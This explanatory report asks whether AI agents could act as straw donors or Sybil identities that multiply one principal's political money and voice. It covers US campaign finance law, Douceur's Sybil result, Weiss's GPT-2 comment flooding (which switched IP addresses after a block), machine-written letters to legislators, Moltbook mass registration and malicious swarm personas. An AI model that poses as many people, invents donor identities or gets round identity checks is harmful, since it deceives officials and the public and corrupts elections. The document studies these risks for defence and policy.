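# Could AI agents become conduits that multiply one principal's political influence?

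## What are straw donors, conduits and Sybil attacks?

A straw donor is a person or company that appears in campaign records as the giver of money somebody else supplied. United States election law forbids this because two of its main safeguards, a cap on how much one donor may give a candidate and public reports that list donors by name, depend on knowing who gave what. A donor who can pass for a hundred people evades both. A similar trick can work outside campaign finance, because officials tend to take many separate letters or comments as a sign that many people care. Computer scientists call the general tactic, in which one participant in a network poses as many, a Sybil attack.

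Most of this used to require people, because somebody had to find employees or relatives who would lend their names, or pay a firm to drum up letters. AI agents, which are software systems that can make payments, open accounts and send messages on someone's behalf, may do much of that work cheaply, and one customer can run many of them at once. No known case applies the straw donor ban to an AI agent, so any account of how the current rules would treat one is an inference from cases about humans and companies.

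### Limits and disclosure

In the 2025–26 election cycle, an individual could give a candidate for federal office up to $3,500 per election. This limit applied from 6 November 2024 to the general election of 3 November 2026 (Stoetzer, 2025, *Contribution limits for 2025-2026*), so it has just lapsed. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), the civil regulator of federal campaign finance, adjusts the limit for inflation only in odd-numbered years, so the next one is due in 2027.

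The $3,500 limit applies separately to each candidate and each election. Primary and general elections count separately, as the FEC's *Individual contributions to federal candidates and committees* (2020) explains, so someone who backs a candidate through both may give $7,000. The chart in the FEC's *Understanding ways to support federal candidates* lists a cap for each kind of recipient, such as $5,000 a year to an ordinary political action committee (PAC) and $44,300 a year to a national party committee, but no cap on what one person may give to all candidates together. A rich donor may therefore lawfully write a $3,500 cheque to each of a hundred candidates, but may not write all hundred cheques to the same candidate.

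Alongside the contribution limits, disclosure rules require a committee to identify every individual who gives it more than $200 in a cycle (or a calendar year, for PACs and parties) by name, mailing address, occupation and employer. The FEC must publish the reports within 48 hours of receiving them. The committee only has to make its "best efforts" to get these details, which means asking in writing and asking at least once more if the donor doesn't answer. A false donor who gave a plausible answer would presumably satisfy this requirement.

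Super PACs, which are committees that spend independently of candidates, may accept contributions of any size but may not give money to candidates or parties. They grew out of *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court's 2010 decision allowing unlimited corporate and union spending on elections, and a later case, *SpeechNow*. If a super PAC plans an advertisement with a campaign, the law treats the cost as a contribution to that campaign. Super PACs must report their donors, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, the reports do not necessarily reveal where the money originally came from. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists foreign nationals, federal contractors and national banks as prohibited from contributing.

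Donors can give far more to super PACs than to candidates. In October 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave $3,300 each to Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, then the legal maximum. The following January a company Altman had cofounded gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Donald Trump, according to the Brennan Center. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife have since given $12.5 million each to another super PAC, Leading the Future, as Good Morning America (2026) reported from FEC filings. None of them needed straw donors to give that much to super PACs, and the public knows about the contributions because the filings name the donors.

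### Straw donors and true sources

Federal law (52 U.S.C. § 30122) prohibits making a political contribution in another person's name, knowingly letting one's name be used for such a contribution, or knowingly accepting one. The person who supplied the money is the true source, or "true contributor" in the regulations. According to the FEC's *Contributions in the Name of Another are Strictly Prohibited* (2014), in the usual scheme a donor who has already reached the contribution limit gives money to someone else, who contributes it to the same candidate. Companies have done this by paying bonuses that employees then contribute to a campaign.

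People use straw donors to get round bans on giving as well as to exceed contribution limits. Inside Political Law, a blog of the law firm Covington, cites the commentator Dinesh D'Souza as an example of exceeding the limit. He pleaded guilty to reimbursing other people's contributions to a Senate candidate. The blog also describes foreign nationals who give through others, and company owners who reimburse employees to get round the ban on corporate gifts to candidates. Even one straw donor is useful to a donor who cannot lawfully give anything.

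People use straw donors to give to super PACs to conceal where the money came from, since there is no contribution limit to evade. The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that brings complaints to the FEC, described two alleged cases from 2022 in *Straw Donor Schemes Recently Funneled Over $920,000 to Single-Candidate Super PACs*. In one, somebody registered a Delaware corporation called Leadership Action Fund nine days after a super PAC had registered with the FEC. About a month later the corporation, which had no known activity, assets or income, gave the super PAC more than $620,000, and the super PAC spent heavily on a Senate runoff in Oklahoma. In the other, a three-month-old Missouri company with no visible business gave $300,000. These are a complainant's allegations, and the sources of the money remained unknown. If the sources were eligible donors, though, they could have given the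 same sums under their own names.

### Two meanings of "conduit"

The word conduit causes trouble because it covers both a perfectly respectable intermediary and a crooked one.

A conduit can be lawful. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Earmarked contributions* defines a conduit as "any person who receives and forwards an earmarked contribution" to a candidate. A contribution is earmarked when the giver designates which candidate will receive it. The conduit must report the original source to both the FEC and the candidate. In an example from the FEC's *Contributions received through conduits*, Mary Smith gives $2,500 to the Mount Vernon Association PAC with instructions to forward it to Martha Washington's committee. The committee's report lists Smith as the contributor and the PAC as the conduit, and the $2,500 counts against Smith's contribution limit but not the PAC's. If the PAC had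 any say in choosing the candidate, the whole amount would count against both limits. Using a lawful conduit therefore does not increase how much a contributor can give.

Online donation platforms work this way. WinRed, which serves Republicans, tells campaigns that every contribution it forwards is earmarked and that both the platform and the campaign must report it. ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart, spent much of 2026 fending off Republican investigations, although the pressure appears to be easing, according to *GOP Investigations of ActBlue Face Uncertain Future* (Greenwood, 2026). Platforms that are registered committees have a stricter reporting duty than the campaigns they serve, since they must disclose every earmarked gift, however small. If someone split $350,000 into $200 gifts under 1,750 names, the platform would have to list every name in its report, even though the candidate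 would not have to list any.

An illegal conduit is a straw donor under another name, and lawyers often call the offence a "conduit contribution". The money may take the same route as it would through a legal conduit; the offence is hiding its source. If the Mount Vernon Association PAC had forwarded Smith's $2,500 as its own gift without disclosing that it came from Smith, the transfer would match the first example of a forbidden contribution in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Contributions in the name of another; cash contributions*.

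### Principals, agents and identities

In this report, an AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal it was given. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that "pursue complex goals with significant autonomy", planning and carrying out tasks in many steps. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts.

"Principal" is a legal term that fits AI agents imperfectly. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes the standard definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American common law on agency. Under that definition, a principal agrees that an agent shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Software does not consent in that sense, so an AI agent is probably not a legal agent under this definition, though somebody is still behind it and benefits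 from what it does.

The principal is not always the one who gave the agent its latest instruction. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request for its services, human or AI, so an agent that calls on a second agent becomes that agent's user. Finding the principal therefore means tracing the requests back to a person or an organisation. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib call this "thin" identification in *How to Count AIs* (2026), and they expect it to be hard because agents can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish. One commercial product they cite, Kimi K2.5, can direct a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents on a single task. For election law, it should hardly matter whether the swarm counts as a hundred agents or one, provided someone can establish that there is one principal.

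A Sybil attack exploits the same difference between a visible identity and the actor behind it. The term comes from *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper on computer networks by the Microsoft researcher Douceur. These networks protected data by spreading copies over several remote machines, on the assumption that the machines were independent. Douceur distinguished an entity, the actual machine or operator, from an identity, which is all that other participants can see. An entity that forges several identities may end up holding all the copies, which defeats the protection. Douceur argued that without a trusted authority to certify identities, such attacks are practically always possible in a large network.

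In politics, the entity behind a Sybil attack is the principal, and the identities are the names on a donor list or signed to comments. A straw donor scheme is therefore a Sybil attack on the contribution limit. The analogy is loose in one respect, because a recruited straw donor is a real person with a real address. Only the donor's independence is fake, since the money comes from someone else, who usually also chooses the candidate.

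Moltbook, a social network built for AI agents, gives some idea of how many agents one person can run. Fortune (2026) reported that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 humans behind the site's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. But according to The Daily Wire's *Did AI Social Network Moltbook Need Humans After All?*, Wiz's own researcher Gal Nagli had registered about 500,000 of the accounts. Without those, the average drops to roughly 59. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Moltbook as evidence of identity fabrication, which seems a little strong, because running 59 agents on a site meant for agents deceives only readers who take them for 59 independent participants.

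### One principal, 100 agents and $350,000

Suppose a principal has 100 AI agents and $350,000 to spend on helping one candidate win an election. The principal can lawfully give the candidate only $3,500, one per cent of the money, but could get all of it to the candidate by splitting it among 100 false donors.

The amount a principal can deliver depends on the number of usable names, not the number of agents. A hundred agents paying in the principal's own name can give only $3,500 in total, while one agent with a hundred usable names can deliver $350,000. Because $3,500 is well over the $200 threshold, each name has to come with an address, an occupation and an employer. The principal must still borrow those details from willing people, steal them or make them up, though agents might help with any of these.

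Using the same hundred names doesn't let the principal give more to a super PAC, since the principal could give it $350,000 openly. But it does hide who gave the money, and it may also make one rich backer look like a hundred moderately generous ones, which some campaigns would value in itself.

The agents could also write to the government directly. Federal agencies invite public comments on the rules they propose, and 100 agents writing 100 comments each would produce 10,000. If each agent instead wrote once to all 535 members of Congress, they would send 53,500 messages. This multiplies the principal's voice instead of their money, so contribution limits don't apply. Even in election campaigns, individuals may send unlimited political emails without identifying themselves, under the FEC's guidance on supporting federal candidates.

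Money, formal comments and general advocacy need separate treatment, mainly because the number of participants matters differently in each. Under the contribution limit, each additional donor raises the total that can be given by $3,500, whereas a super PAC's intake depends only on the dollars given. An agency making a rule is supposed to weigh the arguments in the comments it receives rather than count them, so 10,000 comments that make the same point should in principle count for little more than one. In practice, officials and journalists may still treat the number of comments as a measure of public feeling. A legislator's office has no formal rule and can give its mail whatever weight it likes. More generally, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says that Sybil attackers can saturate "any process that uses the number of agents as a signal".

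Where the number of participants doesn't matter, a principal can still use a hundred agents as labour. They can research a rule, look for its weak points and draft a better comment than the principal could have written alone. Sharp and colleagues compare this to directing a workforce, and they worry that well-funded actors could use swarms of agents to overwhelm public consultations. They also expect that cheap agents could help citizens' groups that have never been able to afford staff. This kind of advantage may be unfair, but it involves no false identity as long as the principal signs the result.

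General advocacy is more complicated because the many voices may belong to real people. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) examines what it calls cyborg propaganda, in which a central system decides what to say and when, generative AI writes the text, and human users only approve it for posting from their own accounts. Each account has a real owner, who may well agree with the message. The accounts would all pass a check that each belongs to a different person, even though a single hidden operator had steered them.

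## Can one person's AI agents pass for many people?

Whether one operator can pass for many people depends first on what the other side can check. Douceur worked this out in 2002 for computers that communicate only over a network, and the reasoning applies fairly well to an official who hears from the public only through a web form.

### Douceur's result

A participant has three ways to find out whether two strangers are really separate: it can ask a trusted authority, test them, or rely on participants it has already accepted to vouch for them. Douceur shows that without a trusted authority, testing and vouching both fail in a large system.

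Testing means setting a task that one party could not do for two identities at once, such as a puzzle that uses up a computer's time. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with a hundred times that participant's computing power can solve a hundred puzzles in the time allowed and pass as a hundred participants. Even that limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. If newcomers take it one after another, the attacker can reuse the same machine and present any number of identities.

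Vouching is no better at stopping one person from posing as many. If a newcomer needs ten existing participants to vouch for it, an attacker who controls ten identities can use them to admit as many more as they like. Even an attacker with very modest resources can cheat if the honest participants run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest participants, the attacker could present a different identity to each group of ten and get all 100 identities admitted.

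These defences would work only if all participants had nearly equal resources, tested every identity simultaneously and required more participants to vouch for each identity than there were cheats in the whole system. Douceur thought none of these conditions was realistic in a large system.

A campaign or government agency is less vulnerable, because it can check people's identities with banks, passport offices or voter rolls. The result still applies if it consults no such authority. Douceur also warned that designers may not notice when a system depends on an authority. For example, some networks told machines apart by their internet addresses, so an unrelated change in how addresses were assigned could have left them exposed.

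The time it takes to write a political letter was also a safeguard, though nobody designed it or noticed it. If a decent letter takes half an hour, one person can write sixteen in an eight-hour day. Language models have removed that limit. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, does not restore it, because at best it shows that a human is present, and the same human can solve the next one. Showing that letters come from different people would take something like proof of personhood, a check that each account belongs to a different human.

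### Giving newcomers less weight

Another defence lets doubtful newcomers in but gives them little influence. Johnson (2026) proposes this in *Deliberative Curation* for communities of AI agents that vote on what to include in a shared knowledge base. A new agent's vote has a fixed minimum weight until the agent builds a record of good contributions. Someone who creates many new agents therefore gets a total voting weight equal to the number of agents times that minimum.

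Suppose the minimum weight is one hundredth of an ordinary vote. Then 10,000 new identities together have the weight of 100 ordinary participants. An attacker can offset this discount by creating a hundred times as many identities. In general, matching N ordinary participants takes N/w new identities, where w is the weight of each.

Johnson acknowledges the problem. Creating another agent costs almost nothing, so limiting each identity's influence does little to limit one person's total influence. Making newcomers wait before they gain influence does little to stop a patient attacker. Capping each identity's influence can even make matters worse, because it gives a powerful participant a reason to split into several identities. Johnson therefore wants to add limits on how fast anyone can create identities, and registration costs for their operators.

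Lowering the weight further would also give less say to honest newcomers. They may be most of the participants in a public consultation, since few people regularly comment on proposed rules. The participants with long records would tend to be trade associations and law firms.

Johnson also simulated parts of the scheme, chiefly the weighted voting, with 100 agents of seven kinds, some honest and some not. The simulations left out the arbitration stage and the fast track for undisputed items. Under moderate conditions, 82.6 per cent of accepted items were good, compared with 79.1 per cent under a simple majority vote. When only a quarter of the agents were honest, the figures were 80.7 and 74.0 per cent. But the number of agents stayed fixed, so the simulations tested how well the voting rules work when there are bad voters, but not when somebody keeps adding more of them.

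Contribution limits are no lower for new donors, so someone who has never appeared in a campaign report may give a candidate the same $3,500 as someone who has given for thirty years.

### Machine-written comments

Experiments on whether machine-written messages pass as human date back to at least 2019. Max Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes a test on a live federal proceeding in October of that year. The federal Medicaid website was inviting comments on Idaho's proposal to attach work-reporting requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

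Weiss downloaded 18,896 comments on similar proposals in 17 states, replaced the names of places and governors with Idaho's, and used the edited comments to train the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. The model produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant. A program on an old laptop then opened the comment form, pasted in one comment, submitted it, waited for a random interval and started again.

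The program took a little over four days to submit all 1,001 comments, 55.3 per cent of the 1,810 that the proposal received. After the first 897, the website stopped responding to the laptop's address, so the program switched to 20 addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt and submitted the rest without further trouble. Many of the comments made substantive points about lost coverage or administrative costs, and some included invented personal histories, such as 35 years as a social worker in Idaho. Weiss withdrew them all when the comment period ended.

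Weiss then asked people recruited online to tell the machine's comments from the others. Of 198 recruits, 108 qualified by correctly classifying at least five of six easy examples. Each of them judged 20 comments from a pool of 50 by the machine and 50 by other commenters. They were right 49.63 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

Two features of the design weaken this result. Weiss discarded about half of the comments he read, so the judges saw only the better output of a mediocre model. The judges were also online workers, and an agency official who has read thousands of comments on Medicaid might have done better. The first limitation matters much less now than it did in 2019, because current models write far better than GPT-2 and an operator who still wanted to weed out bad drafts could use another model to do it.

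The test also had little to do with identity, because the program only had to fill in one text box and didn't have to give a name or address or make a payment. Weiss showed that one person could supply most of the comments in a proceeding, on a site that barely checked who was commenting.

### Letters to legislators

Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes a similar experiment on elected officials, which the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran in 2020. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3, the successor to Weiss's model, on these letters and used it to generate more. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators and compared how often each kind got a reply.

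The reply rates differed by only 2 per cent overall and were almost identical on gun control and health care. The machine's letters had a slightly higher reply rate on education, though the difference was not statistically significant. Legislators answered the machine's letters less often on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, but the gap was only about 4 per cent.

Some letters contained clues that AI had written them. One described its author as Rebecca Johnson, a single father, which made at least one legislator suspicious. Kreps and Kriner also noticed that the letters tended to lack details about the legislator's district. An agent that can look up the district before writing could easily add them.

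On average, each legislator received between four and five of these emails. The experiment therefore tests whether an office treats a single machine-written letter as it would a constituent's. It does not show what an office does when 500 such letters arrive on the same bill, which is the case that matters for a principal with many agents.

Software that detects machine-written text is less useful than its accuracy suggests. Kreps and Kriner hoped it might help, and cited detectors that were almost 90 per cent accurate. But if 1,000 of 10,000 letters come from a machine and a detector is right nine times in ten about both kinds, it flags 900 machine-written letters and 900 of the 9,000 human ones, so people wrote half of the letters it flags. A constituent may also ask a chatbot to write a letter they sincerely mean, and a detector cannot distinguish that letter from one sent by a principal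 posing as a thousand people.

Neither experiment seems to have been directly repeated with a current model. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, build on Kreps and Kriner's work. They take it as established that legislators mostly can't tell machine-written messages from human ones, and set out to study how people's attitudes and behaviour change once they know that a message might be machine-written. That seems sensible, because models in 2026 are so much better than GPT-3 that repeating the original test would probably just confirm that short political letters pass as human-written.

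### Counting the people behind Moltbook

Moltbook, a site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, listed 1.5 million agents and 17,000 human owners in its database, an average of 88 agents per owner. These figures come from *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security firm Wiz, which examined the site a few days after its launch. Wiz's researchers found a key in the website's code that let anyone read and alter the whole database, including a table of agents and another of owners with their email addresses.

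This average is less reliable than the press coverage suggested. The table counts each account as an owner, and one person may hold several accounts. The number of owners could also be too low, because linking an agent to a human operator is optional on Moltbook, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Wiz did not publish how many agents each owner had, so a few people with very large fleets could account for most of the total.

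Wiz's own researcher, Gal Nagli, had a very large fleet of accounts, possibly more than the 500,000 that The Daily Wire reported. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reports that Nagli said he had told his AI agent to register 1 million. If the 1.5 million total includes all of those, everyone else averaged about 29 accounts each instead of 59.

Nagli's accounts are better evidence than the average because they show that one person with one agent could create at least half a million identities on a working website. He told Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, that he could register a million in minutes. In Douceur's terms, Moltbook set no test. It had no limit on how fast anyone could register and no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, so humans could post as agents with a simple command. Mass registration would presumably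 be harder at a bank or on a donation platform.

Most of the accounts were also silent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) analysed two weeks of posts and comments and found that only 55,932 of the 1.5 million registered agents had written any. Counting registered agents would therefore overstate the number of participating agents by a factor of about 27, and neither figure measures how many people were behind them.

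Li mainly wanted to find out how far humans were directing what the agents posted. The software that most of the agents used wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. Li reasoned that regular posting suggests an agent following its own schedule, while irregular posting suggests a human who keeps stepping in. For each of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classed accounts with a result below 0.5, meaning fairly regular posting, as autonomous and those with a result above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3 per cent of the accounts were autonomous, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

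These percentages are rough. Li's main evidence for the method is that irregular posters made up 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after a 44-hour shutdown. Li says this happened because humans had to log their agents back in. But Li contradicts this elsewhere in the paper, explaining a surge of regular posters in the days after the restart by saying that they needed no such help.

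The paper's evidence of bulk commenting is stronger. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about 32 per cent of all comments on the site at that point, and posted nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were usually 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that a single operator ran all four. But their comments were more varied than an average account's, and Li admits that this is evidence against a single operator, unless that operator varied the instructions on purpose.

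If Li is right about the operator, a search for repeated wording would have missed the connection, and only the timing revealed it. The episode also shows that an operator doesn't need many identities to dominate a discussion. Four were enough on a site where people looked at the volume of comments. A count of accounts would have shown the operator as four participants out of tens of thousands.

Moltbook's homepage later listed more than 2.8 million agents, and in March Meta acquired the site, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). Neither fact is much evidence of how many people are involved.

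### What malicious swarms could add

Registering accounts in bulk is a crude form of Sybil attack. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler one. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, and adapt to responses as they arrive. The agents need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. The paper, written by specialists in computing, psychology and political science, is mostly a forecast. It presents the harms as "conditional claims", and much of its discussion of capabilities is about what swarms could or may do.

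The best evidence is for agents' ability to vary their text. Older bot networks repeated themselves, and investigators caught them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. Weiss's model was already producing unique comments by the hundred thousand in 2019, and the four busy accounts on Moltbook also varied their wording. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to vary their posting times as well. Weiss's program did a simple version of this by waiting for random intervals, so the 12-second gaps on Moltbook probably reflect a careless operator more than a technical limit.

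There is less evidence that agents can maintain a persona over time. An agent that could do so might join a local parents' group, chat about schools for months and only then bring up a ballot measure. Giving an agent a character and a memory is easy (agents on Moltbook get theirs from a personality file), but keeping it in character is harder. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month and found that their posts matched their declared personas only weakly, and less so the more they interacted. Their owners may not have cared, but someone running a political campaign would, and could have a second model check each post against the persona before publishing it.

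The same study offers some evidence of adaptation. Agents posted more after a post had attracted many upvotes, and what they wrote next drifted further from their personas. They were evidently responding to their audience, but the drift would make a persona less convincing. Schroeder and colleagues envision a much more deliberate process, in which a swarm would test millions of small variations and spread the ones that work. Advertisers already compare versions of their messages, but their paper cites no swarm that has done this on a political question.

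One operator can direct many agents at once, as Nagli's accounts and commercial products with a hundred sub-agents show. Schroeder and colleagues do not describe an operation that combined all five of their properties. Most of those properties have been engineered separately as of late 2026, so it would be unwise to treat the combination as remote, though its effect on people remains speculative.

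Schroeder and colleagues expect this effect to come mainly from false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, but a crowd is a good guide only if its members judge independently. A hundred personas controlled by one principal just repeat one judgement a hundred times. Johnson raises a related problem that involves no deceit. Agents built on the same language model tend to make the same mistakes, so even a hundred agents with a hundred different principals may be less independent than they look.

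Defenders also risk mistaking a real crowd for a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues point out that grassroots campaigns often come in sudden bursts. AI tools can also help people who lack the time or don't write the language well to take part. A filter strict enough to stop a convincing swarm might well stop these people too.

### Passing as human and changing a decision

There is good evidence that false comments and letters can get through submission forms and convince readers that they come from real people, but very little that they change what officials do. The evidence therefore doesn't show that a principal with many agents gets the decision it wants.

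Weiss withdrew the comments before they could affect the outcome. Even if they had stayed in, their number might not have mattered. Weiss explains that federal officials had to reject a proposal if comments offered relevant evidence that it would not further Medicaid's objectives, and that courts had already blocked approvals in three states after officials neglected such comments. A single good argument could therefore matter a great deal, whether a person or a bot wrote it.

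Kreps and Kriner came closer to measuring influence, since the legislators replied to the letters. But an office can answer a letter politely and then ignore it, and the study did not track votes or positions. Linking either to the letters would be hard, because on any real bill, or in recent comment campaigns over air-quality rules, officials also hear from lobbyists, colleagues and genuine constituents.

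Schroeder and colleagues cite a precedent that suggests it is hard to sway the public this way. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large network of fake accounts on Twitter. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that humans ran that operation, with the costs and delays this involves, and that it also aimed to spread distrust. Both points are fair, but the case still shows that a huge volume of messages from fake accounts can reach few people and have no measurable effect.

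Messages from fake constituents may do damage even if they persuade nobody. Kreps and Kriner argue that mail has been a useful signal because writing takes effort, and that officials who know a machine can write it will have reason to discount all their mail. They suggest that legislators might turn to polls and town meetings instead. A principal would gain nothing directly from letters that nobody believes, but real constituents who write would also lose influence, which would help a principal whose opponents rely on letters more than it does.

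Passing as a donor would be almost enough for an agent to have an effect. It would not have to persuade anyone, because once the committee accepts the gift, the candidate has up to $3,500 more to spend, whether or not the donor exists. None of these experiments tested whether an agent could pass as a donor, which requires plausible personal details and a means of payment and is much harder than passing in Weiss's text box.

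## Does the ban on giving in another's name cover gifts made through AI agents?

Someone who funds a campaign contribution under a false name has probably broken Section 30122, the federal ban on giving in another's name. The ban, which is a single sentence, also covers those who lend their names to such a contribution or accept it. Courts have interpreted it in cases about people who paid employees, relatives and associates to give.

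### Is software a "person"?

Section 30122 applies only to a "person" and forbids giving in the name of "another person". The definition of the word for campaign finance law, in 52 U.S.C. § 30101(11), "includes" an individual, a partnership, a committee, an association, a corporation, a labour organisation and any other organisation or group of persons, but not the federal government.

An AI agent doesn't fit any of these categories well. Courts usually take "individual" to mean a human being. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, read it that way in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) when it held that an AI system could not be the inventor on a patent. A group of agents with different jobs looks a little like an organisation. But the words "any other organisation or group of persons" come at the end of a list of bodies that people form, and judges tend to read such a closing phrase as covering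 only things similar to those listed before it.

The best argument for treating an agent as a person rests on the word "includes", which usually signals that a list is incomplete. A court might add software to the list if that served the purpose of the law, but it is hard to see how it would. If each agent were a person, each might claim its own contribution limit, and anyone could create new donors by copying a file. Such claims would fail whenever somebody traced the money back to the principal, but a court has no obvious reason to invite them. It would almost certainly hold that an agent is not a person.

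If so, an agent cannot itself violate Section 30122. That matters little as long as a principal is behind it, because people and companies are both persons, so the ban still applies to them. A bigger problem is that an agent's name may not be the name of "another person", so a gift listed under it might fall outside the wording of the ban.

### Who makes the contribution?

Federal law defines a contribution as a gift, loan, advance or deposit of money or anything of value "made by any person" to influence a federal election (*Federal Election Commission's Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, 2026). When one person supplies the money and another hands it over, either might count as the person who made the contribution.

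The FEC's regulation, 11 C.F.R. 110.4(b), gives two examples of contributions in another's name. In the first, somebody gives money that a "true contributor" provided and doesn't tell the campaign where it came from. In the second, somebody gives their own money and names another person as the source. In *FEC v. Swallow* (2018), Dee Benson, a federal judge in Utah, called the first a conduit contribution and the second a false name contribution, and observed that they achieve the same result.

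The leading case on conduits is *United States v. O'Donnell*, decided in 2010 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. O'Donnell was a Los Angeles lawyer accused of getting employees and relatives to contribute to a presidential campaign in their own names with his money. The court held that the ban "unambiguously applies" to someone who solicits others to give in their own names and either advances the money or promises to repay them and does so. Two Georgia voters, Lewicki and Shklovsky, stress in *Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) that O'Donnell did not need power over the contributors, who could have refused, and that it was enough that he had arranged to fund the gifts.

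The Seventh Circuit followed in 2011 with *United States v. Boender*, in which a Chicago property developer had reimbursed other people's gifts to the congressional campaign of an alderman's aunt. The D.C. Circuit had already accepted in 1999, in *United States v. Kanchanalak*, that a person who reimburses an intermediary makes a contribution. None of these rulings depended on how the donor contacted or paid the intermediaries. A principal who tells an AI agent to find and repay donors should therefore be in the same legal position as one who tells a secretary to do it.

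In *United States v. Whittemore* (2015), another Ninth Circuit case, a Nevada developer named Whittemore gave money to employees and relatives and suggested that they contribute to a Senate campaign. Most did so within a day. He argued that the money was an unconditional gift, so the recipients were contributing their own money. The court held that even an unconditional gift could finance a conduit contribution if the recipient contributed at the giver's suggestion.

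*Whittemore* leaves a rather fine line between a straw donor and an employee who donates from a bonus. If a company pays its usual bonuses and some employees happen to give to a campaign, the money is theirs and they have done nothing wrong. If the boss mentions a candidate while handing out the bonuses, the boss may have made the contributions. It is unsettled how faint the suggestion can be and still count, which could matter a good deal for AI agents because they can send each recipient a slightly different hint.

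The ban does not clearly cover people who help someone else break it. In 1989 the FEC added a rule against knowingly helping someone to give in another's name, but District Judge Benson struck it down in *Swallow* because the statute covers only those who make the contribution, lend their names or accept it. A company that sells an AI agent is at most a helper if a customer uses the agent to recruit straw donors, so it is probably not liable under Section 30122 if it neither supplied the money nor lent a name. However, Benson's decision does not bind other courts, and prosecutors can still use the general criminal laws on conspiracy and on aiding an offence.

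### Who has to know?

The word "knowingly" applies to those who lend their names and those who accept the money, but it does not appear in the clause about making a contribution. On a literal reading, someone could therefore break the civil law by contributing in another person's name without realising it.

People seldom fill in a donation form under the wrong name by accident, but an AI agent might. It could use a spouse's details saved in a browser, or a human assistant's name because the assistant set up the account. The principal would then have unintentionally given in another person's name. Three FEC commissioners wrote in a 2023 statement that a person violates the ban by "knowingly" soliciting a straw donor and paying for the gift, which suggests that they would not hold an unwitting principal liable. But their statement concerned straw donors, and the FEC needs four votes to act.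 A criminal case would require more than an accidental violation, and a scheme the agent devised by itself raises separate questions about who is responsible.

People whose names are used and campaigns that receive the money break the ban only if they act knowingly. Someone whose name was stolen has not permitted its use, and a campaign that believes a false donor is real does not knowingly accept an improper contribution. The principal may therefore be the only person who has broken the ban in a false-name scheme run by software. In an ordinary straw donor scheme, investigators can also put pressure on everyone who lent a name.

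### *Lewicki v. FEC*

The most detailed current argument about the ban comes from a lawsuit that does not involve AI. Lewicki and Shklovsky, represented by the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), are suing the FEC for dropping their complaint about $5 million that an unknown source provided before the 2020 Senate elections in Georgia.

They allege that the money went first to a nonprofit founded in March 2020, the American Coalition for Conservative Policies. It passed $3.1 million to a second new nonprofit, Policies, Solutions and Action for America (PSAA), and $1.8 million to a third, RightOn Issues. PSAA reported no assets on 13 July. Three days later it gave $1 million to Georgia United Victory, a super PAC that was 15 days old, and it later added $475,000. PSAA also sent $1.5 million to RightOn Issues, which gave $1.32 million to Georgia United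 Victory and two other super PACs in September. The first two nonprofits then closed. Of the $5 million, $2.795 million reached super PACs, which named only PSAA and RightOn Issues as the donors.

According to Lewicki and Shklovsky, the money took this route so that no nonprofit would spend most of its funds on elections. A group that does so may have to register as a political committee and disclose its donors. Their original complaint, as the FEC (2026) quotes it in its August reply brief, explained how a chain of nonprofits avoids this. The first spends just under half its money on elections and gives the rest to a second, which does the same, so more than 70 per cent of the original sum can go to elections. If each spends 49 per cent, the total is about 74 per cent, and a third nonprofit would raise it to about 87 per cent.

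The FEC's lawyers recommended an investigation, but in June 2024 the commissioners split three to three on whether there was reason to believe anyone had broken the law. In July they voted unanimously to close the file. The three who opposed an investigation then published their reasons, which courts treat as the agency's own when a tie leads to a dismissal.

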